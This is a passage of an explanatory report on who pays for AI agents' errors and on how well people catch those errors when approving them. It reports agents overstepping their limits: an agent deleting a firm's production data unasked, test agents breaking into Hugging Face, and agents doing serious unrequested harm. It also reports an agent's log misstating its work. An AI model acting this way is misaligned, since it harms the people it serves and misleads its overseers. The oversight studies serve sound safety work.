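A small firm can't make up for a missing safeguard by inspecting the model, because it knows even less about the model than the companies that sell agents. Those companies often say they can't see what the underlying model learnt from or explain why it reached a particular result, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk*. The firm may not be able to supervise the agent closely either. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said that agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise in detail. According to Krishnan's *Senators Press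 for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026), Painter used this to argue for more public information about models and incidents, while the subcommittee's chair, Senator Josh Hawley, argued for liability.

Another argument is that protection costs less when the supplier provides it. Suppose a hosting company spends 200,000 euros on a deletion delay that protects 20,000 customers, which is 10 euros per customer. If each customer instead spent four hours arranging its own protection, at 30 euros an hour, it would cost each of them 120 euros, and some would get it wrong.

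### Railway's answer and PocketOS's own part

Abdelwahab replies that the deletion request carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like any other automated command. Tokens with narrower permissions were available, though the option wasn't obvious. He concedes that Railway designed its platform for engineers, while many customers now come through an agent and are much less experienced. That supports Crane's complaint, since Railway was inviting such customers.

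PocketOS made mistakes too. It left a powerful credential in a file that the agent could read, and its most recent usable backup was three months old. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though Crane, who quotes the sentence, calls it "buried". Railway's *Use Cases* advises customers to rehearse restoring their backups, but the advice is undated and Railway may have added it after the incident. A firm that rehearsed losing a whole volume would probably have noticed that the backups were deleted with it.

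Both companies could therefore have prevented the loss. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its data elsewhere, a precaution that made sense long before AI agents, and Railway could have applied the delay it already had in its dashboard. Railway's failure seems more serious because it exposed every customer, and because a customer had lost a volume in the same way eleven days earlier.

The car-rental firms had the least control, since they didn't choose Railway, create the token or start the agent. A rule that made suppliers pay for such losses would let PocketOS claim against Railway, but PocketOS would also face claims from the rental firms, because it was their supplier.

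### Whom a customer can sue

An agent can't be sued because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing a court could award to the injured party. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, identifies four parties that could be sued instead: the developer of the model, the company that sold the agent, the business that used it and the employee who set it running.

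US agency law tends to hold the business responsible. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was acting for their own purposes, but a firm can't use that defence for a tool. In nearly every US state, a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind the firm even if nobody reviewed it. If the shop's agent ordered 500 lamps, the shop would probably have to pay for them.

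The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt there were 90 days to apply for a bereavement discount, but its answer linked to a page on the airline's website that said the discount didn't apply after travel.

The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and lose money as a result. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have followed the link and found the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

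As a small-claims ruling, the decision doesn't bind other courts, though Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same result. Moffatt sued only the airline, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a software supplier should share the cost.

Someone who can't base a claim on a contract or a false statement may still sue for negligence. They would argue that the firm failed to take reasonable precautions when using an agent it knew, or should have known, was risky. If the shop's agent sent one customer's address to another, a court might ask what the agent could read, whether anyone had tested it and whether the shop had ignored earlier complaints. A founder who had given the agent every customer's records and never looked at its emails would have a weak defence.

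California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. Because the law treats developers and users alike, it stops the shop from blaming the agent but doesn't shift liability to the supplier.

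Suppliers can also be liable. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead, without deciding whether the company was at fault. The ruling may not help a shop much, because US courts often refuse product liability claims for purely financial losses, such as money paid out in wrong refunds, and leave the parties to their contract.

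The EU's AI Act also places duties on the business that uses a system. If the system counts as high-risk, the business must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs. These duties were postponed and now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Small firms face lower maximum fines but aren't exempt. An agent that handles lamp refunds is probably not high-risk, but one that screened the shop's job applicants probably would be.

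### "Solely responsible"

The contract between a firm and its supplier usually matters more than any of this. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compares the terms of widely used coding tools and observes that, in practice, these terms define who is accountable for what the tools do.

Cursor, whose agent deleted the PocketOS data, has a clause in its *Terms of Service* on running code automatically, without manual review. A customer who switches this feature on accepts all the risks, including data loss, and is "SOLELY RESPONSIBLE FOR ANY IMPACT". The customer must also provide the safeguards, testing and monitoring. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, the terms took effect on 13 January 2026, before the deletion. Crane doesn't say whether he had switched the feature on. If he had, the clause would be a serious obstacle to a claim against Cursor,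 although he might still argue that Cursor's advertising had misled him.

Meta's Commercial Terms, in force since 30 October 2026, apply to any business with a Facebook page or a WhatsApp Business account. Businesses "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of the AI features, as quoted in National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. Separate terms for Meta's Business Agents require the business to indemnify Meta, which means covering its losses and legal fees if someone sues over what the agent did. If an agent misstated a shop's refund policy on WhatsApp, the shop could face a claim from its customer and then a bill from Meta. The only option for a business that disagrees with the terms is to stop using Meta's products for business.

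Smaller suppliers use similar wording. Sanity sells content-management software, and its *AI Credits Terms of Service* (2026) make subscribers "solely responsible" for actions taken in reliance on AI outputs. According to ConductAtlas, the hosting company Fly.io also makes customers "solely responsible" for backups and accepts no obligation to keep copies of their data.

Public criticism can change a supplier's terms when a single shop can't. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI narrowed the terms of a new service for businesses on 18 November, hours after a reporter contacted the company. Lawyers had warned that the original wording could make customers give up claims unrelated to the service. Businesses still waive some claims connected with the AI agents they run on the service.

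Mondaq proposes a fairer division of responsibility for companies that can negotiate. A supplier that rents its model from another company can't honestly guarantee what the model will do, but it can make firm promises about what the agent may do, how the customer's data is protected and what record the agent leaves, because it controls those. The shop can't rewrite a standard contract, but it can compare suppliers on these points before buying. A supplier that offers a refund cap and a complete log is probably a better choice than one with a slightly more capable model.

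### The AI Agent Accountability Act

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agents were doing. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) concludes that existing law may not give a clear answer.

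On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill to close this gap, the AI Agent Accountability Act. It covers two groups, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*:

- **Operators**, here meaning whoever runs an agent, would be liable if they knowingly ran one that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- **Developers** would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.

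The US attorney general and the states' attorneys general could also go to court to stop either group.

The bill would do little for the shop, because neither a refund outside the 30-day window nor an email that invents a policy is hacking. It might not have covered the PocketOS deletion either, since the agent used the customer's own valid token on the customer's own data. The bill could also add to a small firm's risks. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley describes agents as products whose makers should answer for reckless design, but he also wants users to be liable for reckless deployment.

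The bill is not law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, and Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

Other proposals in Congress concentrate on developers. One House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the companies that develop them, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal register of trusted agents and a duty for them to put the user's interests first, as fiduciaries must. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* presents his plan as protection for consumers, so it may not help a business that buys an agent.

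### What insurance might cover

Insurance could pay for some losses that a supplier's contract leaves with the firm, but an existing policy may not cover the agent. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability cover. Two shops with otherwise similar policies may therefore have different protection.

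General liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and certain advertising claims. Even without an AI exclusion, it probably wouldn't reimburse the shop for mistaken refunds. Policies for professional errors or cyber incidents may come closer to covering them, depending on the wording. Many cyber policies are written mainly for attacks by outsiders, so the founder should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers an error by software using a valid password. The founder could also ask whether it pays for the shop's own losses or only for claims by other people.

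### Paying for a loss and preventing it

The party that pays for an error is often not the one that could have prevented it. Many legal scholars argue that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply, because that gives them a reason to prevent it. For an agent's errors, that party varies from case to case.

| Error | Cheapest prevention | Who bears the loss at first |
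|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a production volume in one call | The host delays every deletion; the customer keeps a copy elsewhere | The customer and the people it serves |
| An agent pays a refund twice after a time-out | The payment company recognises and rejects the repeated request | The shop |
| The instructions give customers 60 days instead of 30 | A second person at the shop reads the instructions | The shop |
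| An agent refunds a lamp that the customer never sent back | The shop records returns, and the supplier makes the agent check them | The shop |

Supplier responsibility makes most sense for the first two errors, because a host or payment company can prevent them for all its customers at once, and a shop may not know that the weakness exists. Holding the supplier responsible makes little sense for the 60-day typing error, since the supplier cannot know the shop's returns policy.

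Making suppliers pay for everything would also give the shop less reason to check refunds. On the earlier figures, reviewing a large refund costs the shop 1 euro and prevents an average loss of 4.55 euros. If the supplier repaid 80% of every wrong refund, the review would save the shop only 0.91 euros, which is less than it costs. The shop would do better to stop reviewing, even though each review would still save the shop and supplier together more than it costs. The supplier would probably require checks as a condition of repayment, or leave the shop to bear the first part of each loss, as insurers do.

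The supplier would also pass on the cost to its customers. If one customer in 500 lost 25,200 euros to a runaway agent each year, repaying those losses in full would add about 50 euros to each customer's annual bill. Many founders would pay that to avoid a loss that could close the business. But careful customers would subsidise careless ones unless the supplier charged less to firms that set limits.

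Some suppliers already require human checking. Anthropic's usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, calls for human oversight of high-impact decisions about people, and it also covers businesses that use Claude through another company's product, as Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) explains. In high-risk health, legal and financial uses, a person must have the authority to review and change the model's recommendations, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*. An ordinary lamp refund probably falls outside this rule, but a firm that ignored the rule where it applied would find it harder to blame the supplier.

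Even a generous supplier can compensate only for errors that somebody reports. If the shop's agent makes three wrong refunds a day and nobody notices, the shop never makes a claim. If someone does notice, the shop still has to show which refunds were wrong and that the agent caused the errors, rather than the shop's own instructions. The money may then take months to arrive, which would be too late to help customers like Crane's, who needed their bookings on Saturday morning.

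## Do people catch an agent's errors when asked to approve them?

An approval gate prevents a loss only if the approver notices the bad request. The earlier calculation for the shop was based on the assumption that the office manager would notice 70% of wrong refunds. In experiments published in 2026, reviewers caught from 14% to 76% of the bad items they were shown.

### One dangerous command per session

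The largest experiment produced the lowest figure. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered Claude Code's approval requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

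The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
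| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were less likely to catch the commands that most needed a second check. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed also looked less alarming to the testers.

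People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake. Testers paid to get through a session in a throwaway environment may reasonably assume that no command there can do real damage. A founder asked to approve deleting the firm's own customer records would probably read the request more carefully.

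The testers arguably should have done better, though, because they knew they were being evaluated and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. Having something to lose doesn't guarantee attention either, since Alexey Grigorev let an agent delete his own course platform's database while he was watching.

Each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the experiment measures the average well (sampling error is about 2 percentage points either way) but can't show whether some people are reliably good at this. The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. It also gives no false alarm rate for the experiment, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false alarm rate from March makes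 excessive blocking an unlikely explanation for the checker's score, but that rate came from a different set of commands.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database.

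Users chose their own mode, so the comparison isn't randomised. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so manual sessions may have involved riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 10 in each did serious harm, all of them flagged. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions, so outsiders can't rule this out.

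### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code users reject only 3% of single approval requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. One possible explanation is that people engage more when they can judge what they are approving. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, while a single command may mean little without its context. If so, the office manager should see "refund these 12 orders from the faulty batch" once, with the list attached, instead of 12 separate requests.

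Neither rejection rate measures how many errors people caught, and the gap between the rates has other possible explanations. A user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because anything in it is dangerous. Most single commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them could be close to correct. A plan also gives the user many steps to object to. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently, they would object to something in a 16-step plan 39% of the time without being any more careful.

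A plan also can't cover what an agent does after departing from it. Nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion, so a plan for the staging task would probably not have mentioned one. The shop would still need a check before the few actions that could do serious harm.

Many users avoid approval requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned the permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users who do this may still supervise the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of reading each request.

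### Habituation and over-trust

Research on habituation to repeated prompts and over-trust in reliable systems long predates AI agents. The evidence on habituation comes partly from computer security. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people almost automatically accept consent notices that look like familiar boilerplate, and that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design. Work on over-trust grew out of studies of industrial automation, and *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" of 1983. Automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. Later studies found that reliable automation leads people to monitor it less.

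Habituation and over-trust need different remedies. Sending the office manager fewer requests should reduce habituation, but it may do little about over-trust, which grows with every refund that turns out to be fine.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request. Beyond a certain point, sending the reviewer more actions makes the system less safe, because the harm from fatigue outweighs the benefit of checking more actions. This result comes from a model rather than a trial with people. In the same study, people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not and agreed only moderately, so some apparent misses may be differences of opinion.

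Inattention isn't always the reviewer's fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agent software controls how its processing is presented, so people can't see for themselves what it is doing.

Knowing the risks doesn't seem to help much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of about 200 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more than others for six of the seven types of action. Self-reports are imperfect evidence, but few people would exaggerate how often they skip close review.

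### When the AI is called an employee

The name a firm gives its agent may also affect how well people check its work. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 813 of whom completed a follow-up experiment and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Managers in the same field got the same documents, but the researchers varied the stated author. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts, some that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had written them, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

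On average, labelling the AI an "employee" rather than a "tool" made no significant difference. But among the 23% of surveyed managers whose firms already listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart, those reviewing the work of an "AI employee" scored about 16% lower than those reviewing the output of an "AI tool" (about 0.37, compared with 0.44). The score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of their flags that were correct. Wiles and colleagues therefore measured how accurately managers found errors, not how hard they looked, although MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* calls the result a 16% drop in "monitoring intensity". In the same group, managers reviewing the "AI employee" also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 more to the AI system.

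This finding needs confirmation. If the 23% share held in the experiment, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each label. The paper is a March 2026 draft marked preliminary, and HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that a later version came out in July. Only 9% of the managers surveyed worked at firms with 50 or fewer people. Still, the shop can easily call its agent a tool and write the founder's name next to it.

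The checking in the experiment was also hard however the output was labelled. Managers who thought they were reviewing an AI tool's output caught about 41% of the planted errors, and about three in ten of the items they flagged weren't errors.

In this same experiment, as mentioned earlier, the comparison group's requests for a second review fell from 98% to 45% once asking could cost money. The drop isn't clear evidence of neglect, because the payment rule rewarded managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half the errors and penalised them for asking if they had caught most, so declining was sometimes the right choice. More worryingly, they couldn't judge when they needed help. Their decisions matched their actual performance only 58% of the time, slightly better than chance.

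### Confident reviewers, missed errors

Programmers in a laboratory had the same difficulty judging their own work. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

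In 65 of the 71 cases they did more checking than the study required, but in only 35 did this produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

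Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. This suggests the shop would do better with a reviewer who knows its returns policy and customers than with one who knows about AI.

People seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the supplied checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result is a hint at most.

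A better display doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the last of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm judged whether an agent's answers were correct. They were right 73% of the time with the ordinary display of the agent's steps, and 77% of the time with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. That difference isn't meaningful with so few people. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

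The new display put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent's own record showed as complete, even if that record was wrong. In an earlier study in the series, a participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

### Experiments in which review worked better

Hossain and colleagues tested a display based on a separate record of the agent's actions. A user might tell an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The user can't spot the problem from the request, because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

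They divided 80 volunteers among four displays, and each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions refused | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The original instruction and a full log as well | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
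| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Spelling out the consequence may have added something, but the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. With the extra information, reviewers took about twice as long as with the short description and refused slightly more legitimate actions. Hossain and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and only 20 users saw each display.

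People also did reasonably well in an experiment much closer to the shop's work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background who supervised an agent's everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money, over a simulated day. Of the 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another had a model review them, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence.

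Yan's figures imply that people approving each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach and the model about 54%. The gap is small and may be chance, but the model did not have the lead over people that the classifier had in Anthropic's experiment. The group with standing rules blocked only about 40%. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. They saw about 11 requests each, compared with 18 for the people approving every action, and still approved more of the bad ones. Cutting the number of requests is therefore not enough to make people read them.

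### What this means for the office manager

The experiments used different tasks and different people, so their catch rates aren't strictly comparable. But comparing the experiments shows how unusual Anthropic's set-up was in one respect.

| Experiment | Share caught | How common the problem was |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | 14% | One request in a whole session |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 39% | Two of six tasks |
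| Wiles and colleagues, "AI tool" group | 41% | Errors in every document |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% | Half of all requests |
| Yan, approval of each action | About 60% | 7 of 18 actions |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence spelled out | 76% | Half of all requests |

A reviewer who often sees bad requests has good reason to keep looking for them. This explanation is untested, because none of these experiments varied only how common the problem was. If it is right, the higher figures are too optimistic for the shop, where nearly all requests will be sound. Anthropic's figure may be too pessimistic, because the office manager sees only a few requests a day and knows the money is real.

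The shop can still work out how good its reviewer has to be. Reviewing a large refund saves more than it costs only if the office manager has more than about a 15% chance of noticing an error. On the earlier figures, a review costs 1 euro and saves an average of 6.50 euros (5% of 130) multiplied by that chance. The saving is 4.94 euros at 76% and 2.93 euros at 45%, but only 0.88 euros at 13.6%, which is less than the review costs.

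The founder could use Anthropic's method to estimate how often the office manager really catches errors. Once or twice a month, the founder would send the office manager an invented request that breaks a rule, such as a refund for an order delivered 70 days ago, with no real payment attached. An office manager who noticed 70% of errors would approve two of these in a row only 9% of the time, so two misses would be a reason to change what the requests show or who reads them. Telling the office manager the result may also help. In the programming study, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice probably explains some of the rise.

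## Does a small firm have enough people to check its agents?

Even a reviewer who notices most errors needs time to look for them, and in a firm of eight the reviewer already has another job. Accountants have long dealt with this problem, and one of their basic rules, separation of duties, is that the person who carries out a transaction shouldn't also check it. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, from the US government's audit office (GAO), splits the work into authority, custody and accounting, so that ideally one person approves a payment, another controls the money and a third keeps the records.

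### What auditors advise when staff are few

GAO accepts that some organisations have too few people to split duties and tells them to design other controls. The Charity Commission's *Internal financial controls for charities* (2024), written for England and Wales, is more specific. If a charity can't split the duties, all its trustees can review reports of its transactions. Someone should also compare the accounts with the bank statements every month, and a second person should review the comparison.

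COSO, a US body that publishes a widely used framework for internal controls, gives businesses similar advice. According to Cydney Posner of the law firm Cooley, COSO suggests that managers of smaller companies read system reports, review the documents behind selected transactions, and compare stock counts with the records. Compliance Week explains that other checks can sometimes serve the same purpose as separation of duties, because separation is only a means of reducing risk.

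For a charity where one person does everything, Blue Avocado's *Five Internal Controls for the Very Small Nonprofit* recommends sending the bank statement unopened to a board member, who reads it before the worker has a chance to alter it. In the invented shop, the payment provider could send its daily report straight to the office manager rather than to the mailbox that the agent works in, where the agent might file it away. GBQ's *How To Maintain Effective Controls With Limited Resources* adds that the reviewer should have read-only access at most, so that they can't change the records they are checking.

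Small firms often have none of these substitutes. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by ACFE, the professional body for fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. Organisations with fewer than 100 staff had the highest median loss, at $126,000, and far fewer controls than larger ones. The loss figures in the table are for organisations of all sizes.

| Control | In place, under 100 staff | In place, 100 or more staff | Median loss with the control | Median loss without it |
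|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 41% | 79% | $84,000 | $186,000 |
| Surprise audits | 16% | 52% | $74,000 | $149,000 |
| Data monitoring | 17% | 58% | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | 8% | 32% | $65,000 | $128,000 |

Frauds also ended sooner where these controls existed, after a median of 10 months with management review and 18 without it. This doesn't prove that the controls caused the difference, because an employer that runs surprise audits probably does other things well. A company with 90 employees also has options that a shop with eight doesn't. But reading a report is the cheapest control on the list, and most of the small organisations in the study weren't doing it.

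### Fraud and honest error

ACFE counts only deliberate fraud, and GAO justifies separation of duties as protection against fraud, waste and abuse. An agent that refunds the wrong order is making a mistake rather than committing fraud. Doyle (2024), in *Addressing Internal Control Gaps*, argues that separating duties also guards against mistakes. Warren Averett's *The Small Business's Guide To Compensating Controls* makes the same case with examples such as a bill paid twice on a rushed day, which nobody notices until it causes a cash problem. Both come from accounting firms and rest on experience rather than measurement, but the argument is plausible because a second person can notice a double payment whatever caused it.

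Errors are in one respect easier to find than fraud, because a thief hides the evidence. A mistaken refund is recorded in the payment log with its true date and amount, so checking a few entries at random has a fair chance of finding one.

Other parts of the analogy with employee fraud are weaker. Surprise audits work partly because employees fear being caught, which an agent doesn't. An agent can also lose money much faster. The typical fraud in ACFE's study lasted 12 months, so checking the bank statement monthly could cut it short. The shop's runaway agent would lose 25,200 euros in a weekend, before the monthly statement arrived.

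Separation of duties also fails when two people conspire. Similarly, it doesn't catch an error when both people hold the same wrong belief. If the office manager also thinks that customers have 60 days to return a lamp, having the manager check won't help.

Compulsory holidays expose fraud because someone else takes over the work and sees what the thief has been hiding. The shop could borrow the idea by switching the agent off for one day a month and having the customer-service colleague answer the emails by hand. The colleague would read customers' replies to the agent's earlier decisions and stay in practice at answering emails.

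### How long the checking takes

Checking a refund after the agent has paid it takes about three minutes, because the office manager has to open the order, the return record and the payment log. The two minutes assumed earlier were for an approval request with the evidence attached. Checking all 30 refunds would take 90 minutes a day and cost 45 euros in wages. If an employee needs five minutes to handle a refund by hand, the agent saves 150 minutes a day, and checking every refund would use up more than half of that.

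The three largest refunds take only nine minutes. They are where a single error costs most, but they reveal little about the other 27. Suppose the office manager also checks five of those, chosen at random. That adds 15 minutes, for a total of 24 minutes, or 12 euros a day. If 10% of the refunds are wrong, the chance that the five include at least one wrong refund is

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.41

or 41%. Over five days the office manager checks 25 refunds, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>, about 93%. A reviewer who sees a wrong refund may not recognise it, though. If the office manager recognises only half of them, each refund checked has a 5% chance of exposing an error, and the five-day figure falls to 1 − 0.95<sup>25</sup>, about 72%.

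| Share wrong | Share the reviewer recognises | 1 day (5 checked) | 5 days (25 checked) | 20 days (100 checked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 41% | 93% | Over 99% |
| 10% | Half | 23% | 72% | 99% |
| 1% | All | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | Half | 2% | 12% | 39% |

These figures assume that each refund has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that the refunds to check are chosen at random. The five at the top of the list aren't a random sample, because they may all have come in overnight. The figures also assume that the office manager misses errors by chance. An office manager who has the wrong returns window in mind will miss every late refund, however many they check.

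The sample reveals common errors well but is poor at revealing rare ones. It also corrects few errors by itself. At a 10% error rate, the agent makes about three wrong refunds a day, and the five refunds the office manager checks include, on average, only 0.5 wrong ones. Once an error turns up, somebody has to search the log for others like it. That may be quick if the fault is a late delivery date, because the office manager can sort the log by date, but slow if it is a missing lamp.

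The founder can reduce the checking if it keeps finding no errors. If 1% of refunds were wrong and the office manager recognised every error, 300 checks in a row would be clean less than 5% of the time. At five a day, 300 checks take 60 working days. If the office manager recognises only half the errors, 300 clean checks are evidence only that the error rate is below 2%. After 300 clean checks, five a week might be enough, since errors at a rate of 1% cost the shop about 12 euros a day, the same as the daily checking. The founder should return to five checks a day when the agent gets a new model or new instructions. The Charity Commission likewise tells trustees to review their controls whenever the way a charity operates changes significantly.

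So the shop does have enough people to check its refunds in this limited way.

### Actions that nobody can reverse

Approvals come on top of the daily sample, and their number depends on how much of the agent's work is hard to reverse. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 actions that customers' agents had requested through the company's programming interface. Claude judged 0.8% of them to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

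If that share held everywhere, approvals would take little time. A coding agent that took 1,000 actions a day would need eight approvals, or 24 minutes' work at three minutes each. The shop's agent takes about four actions per refund, or 120 a day, so it would need only about one approval a day.

The shop's real share of irreversible actions must be much higher. Each refund ends with an email to the customer, which Anthropic gives as an example of an irreversible action, so at least 30 of the 120 actions qualify. The payments are also hard to get back. If every irreversible action needed approval, the office manager would be reviewing all 30 refunds again. The shop also has to consider the size of an action, as in the approval design that let refunds of up to 100 euros go through without review.

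The average is low partly because software engineering accounts for nearly half the actions, and much of that work consists of harmless steps such as reading a file. Anthropic sampled single actions rather than whole tasks, so jobs with many small steps count for more. Claude judged each action separately, which can hide harm that builds up over several steps. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the underlying data.

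Anthropic estimates that 73% of the actions had a person involved in some way, but calls this an upper bound because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic argues against rules that require approval for every action, because they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its priority is that someone is in a position to step in. That may work for programmers, who are usually at the screen and can interrupt the agent. But the shop's agent works through the mailbox while everyone is busy with something else, so the shop needs approvals for the large refunds and the daily sample for the rest.

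### One person, or nobody there

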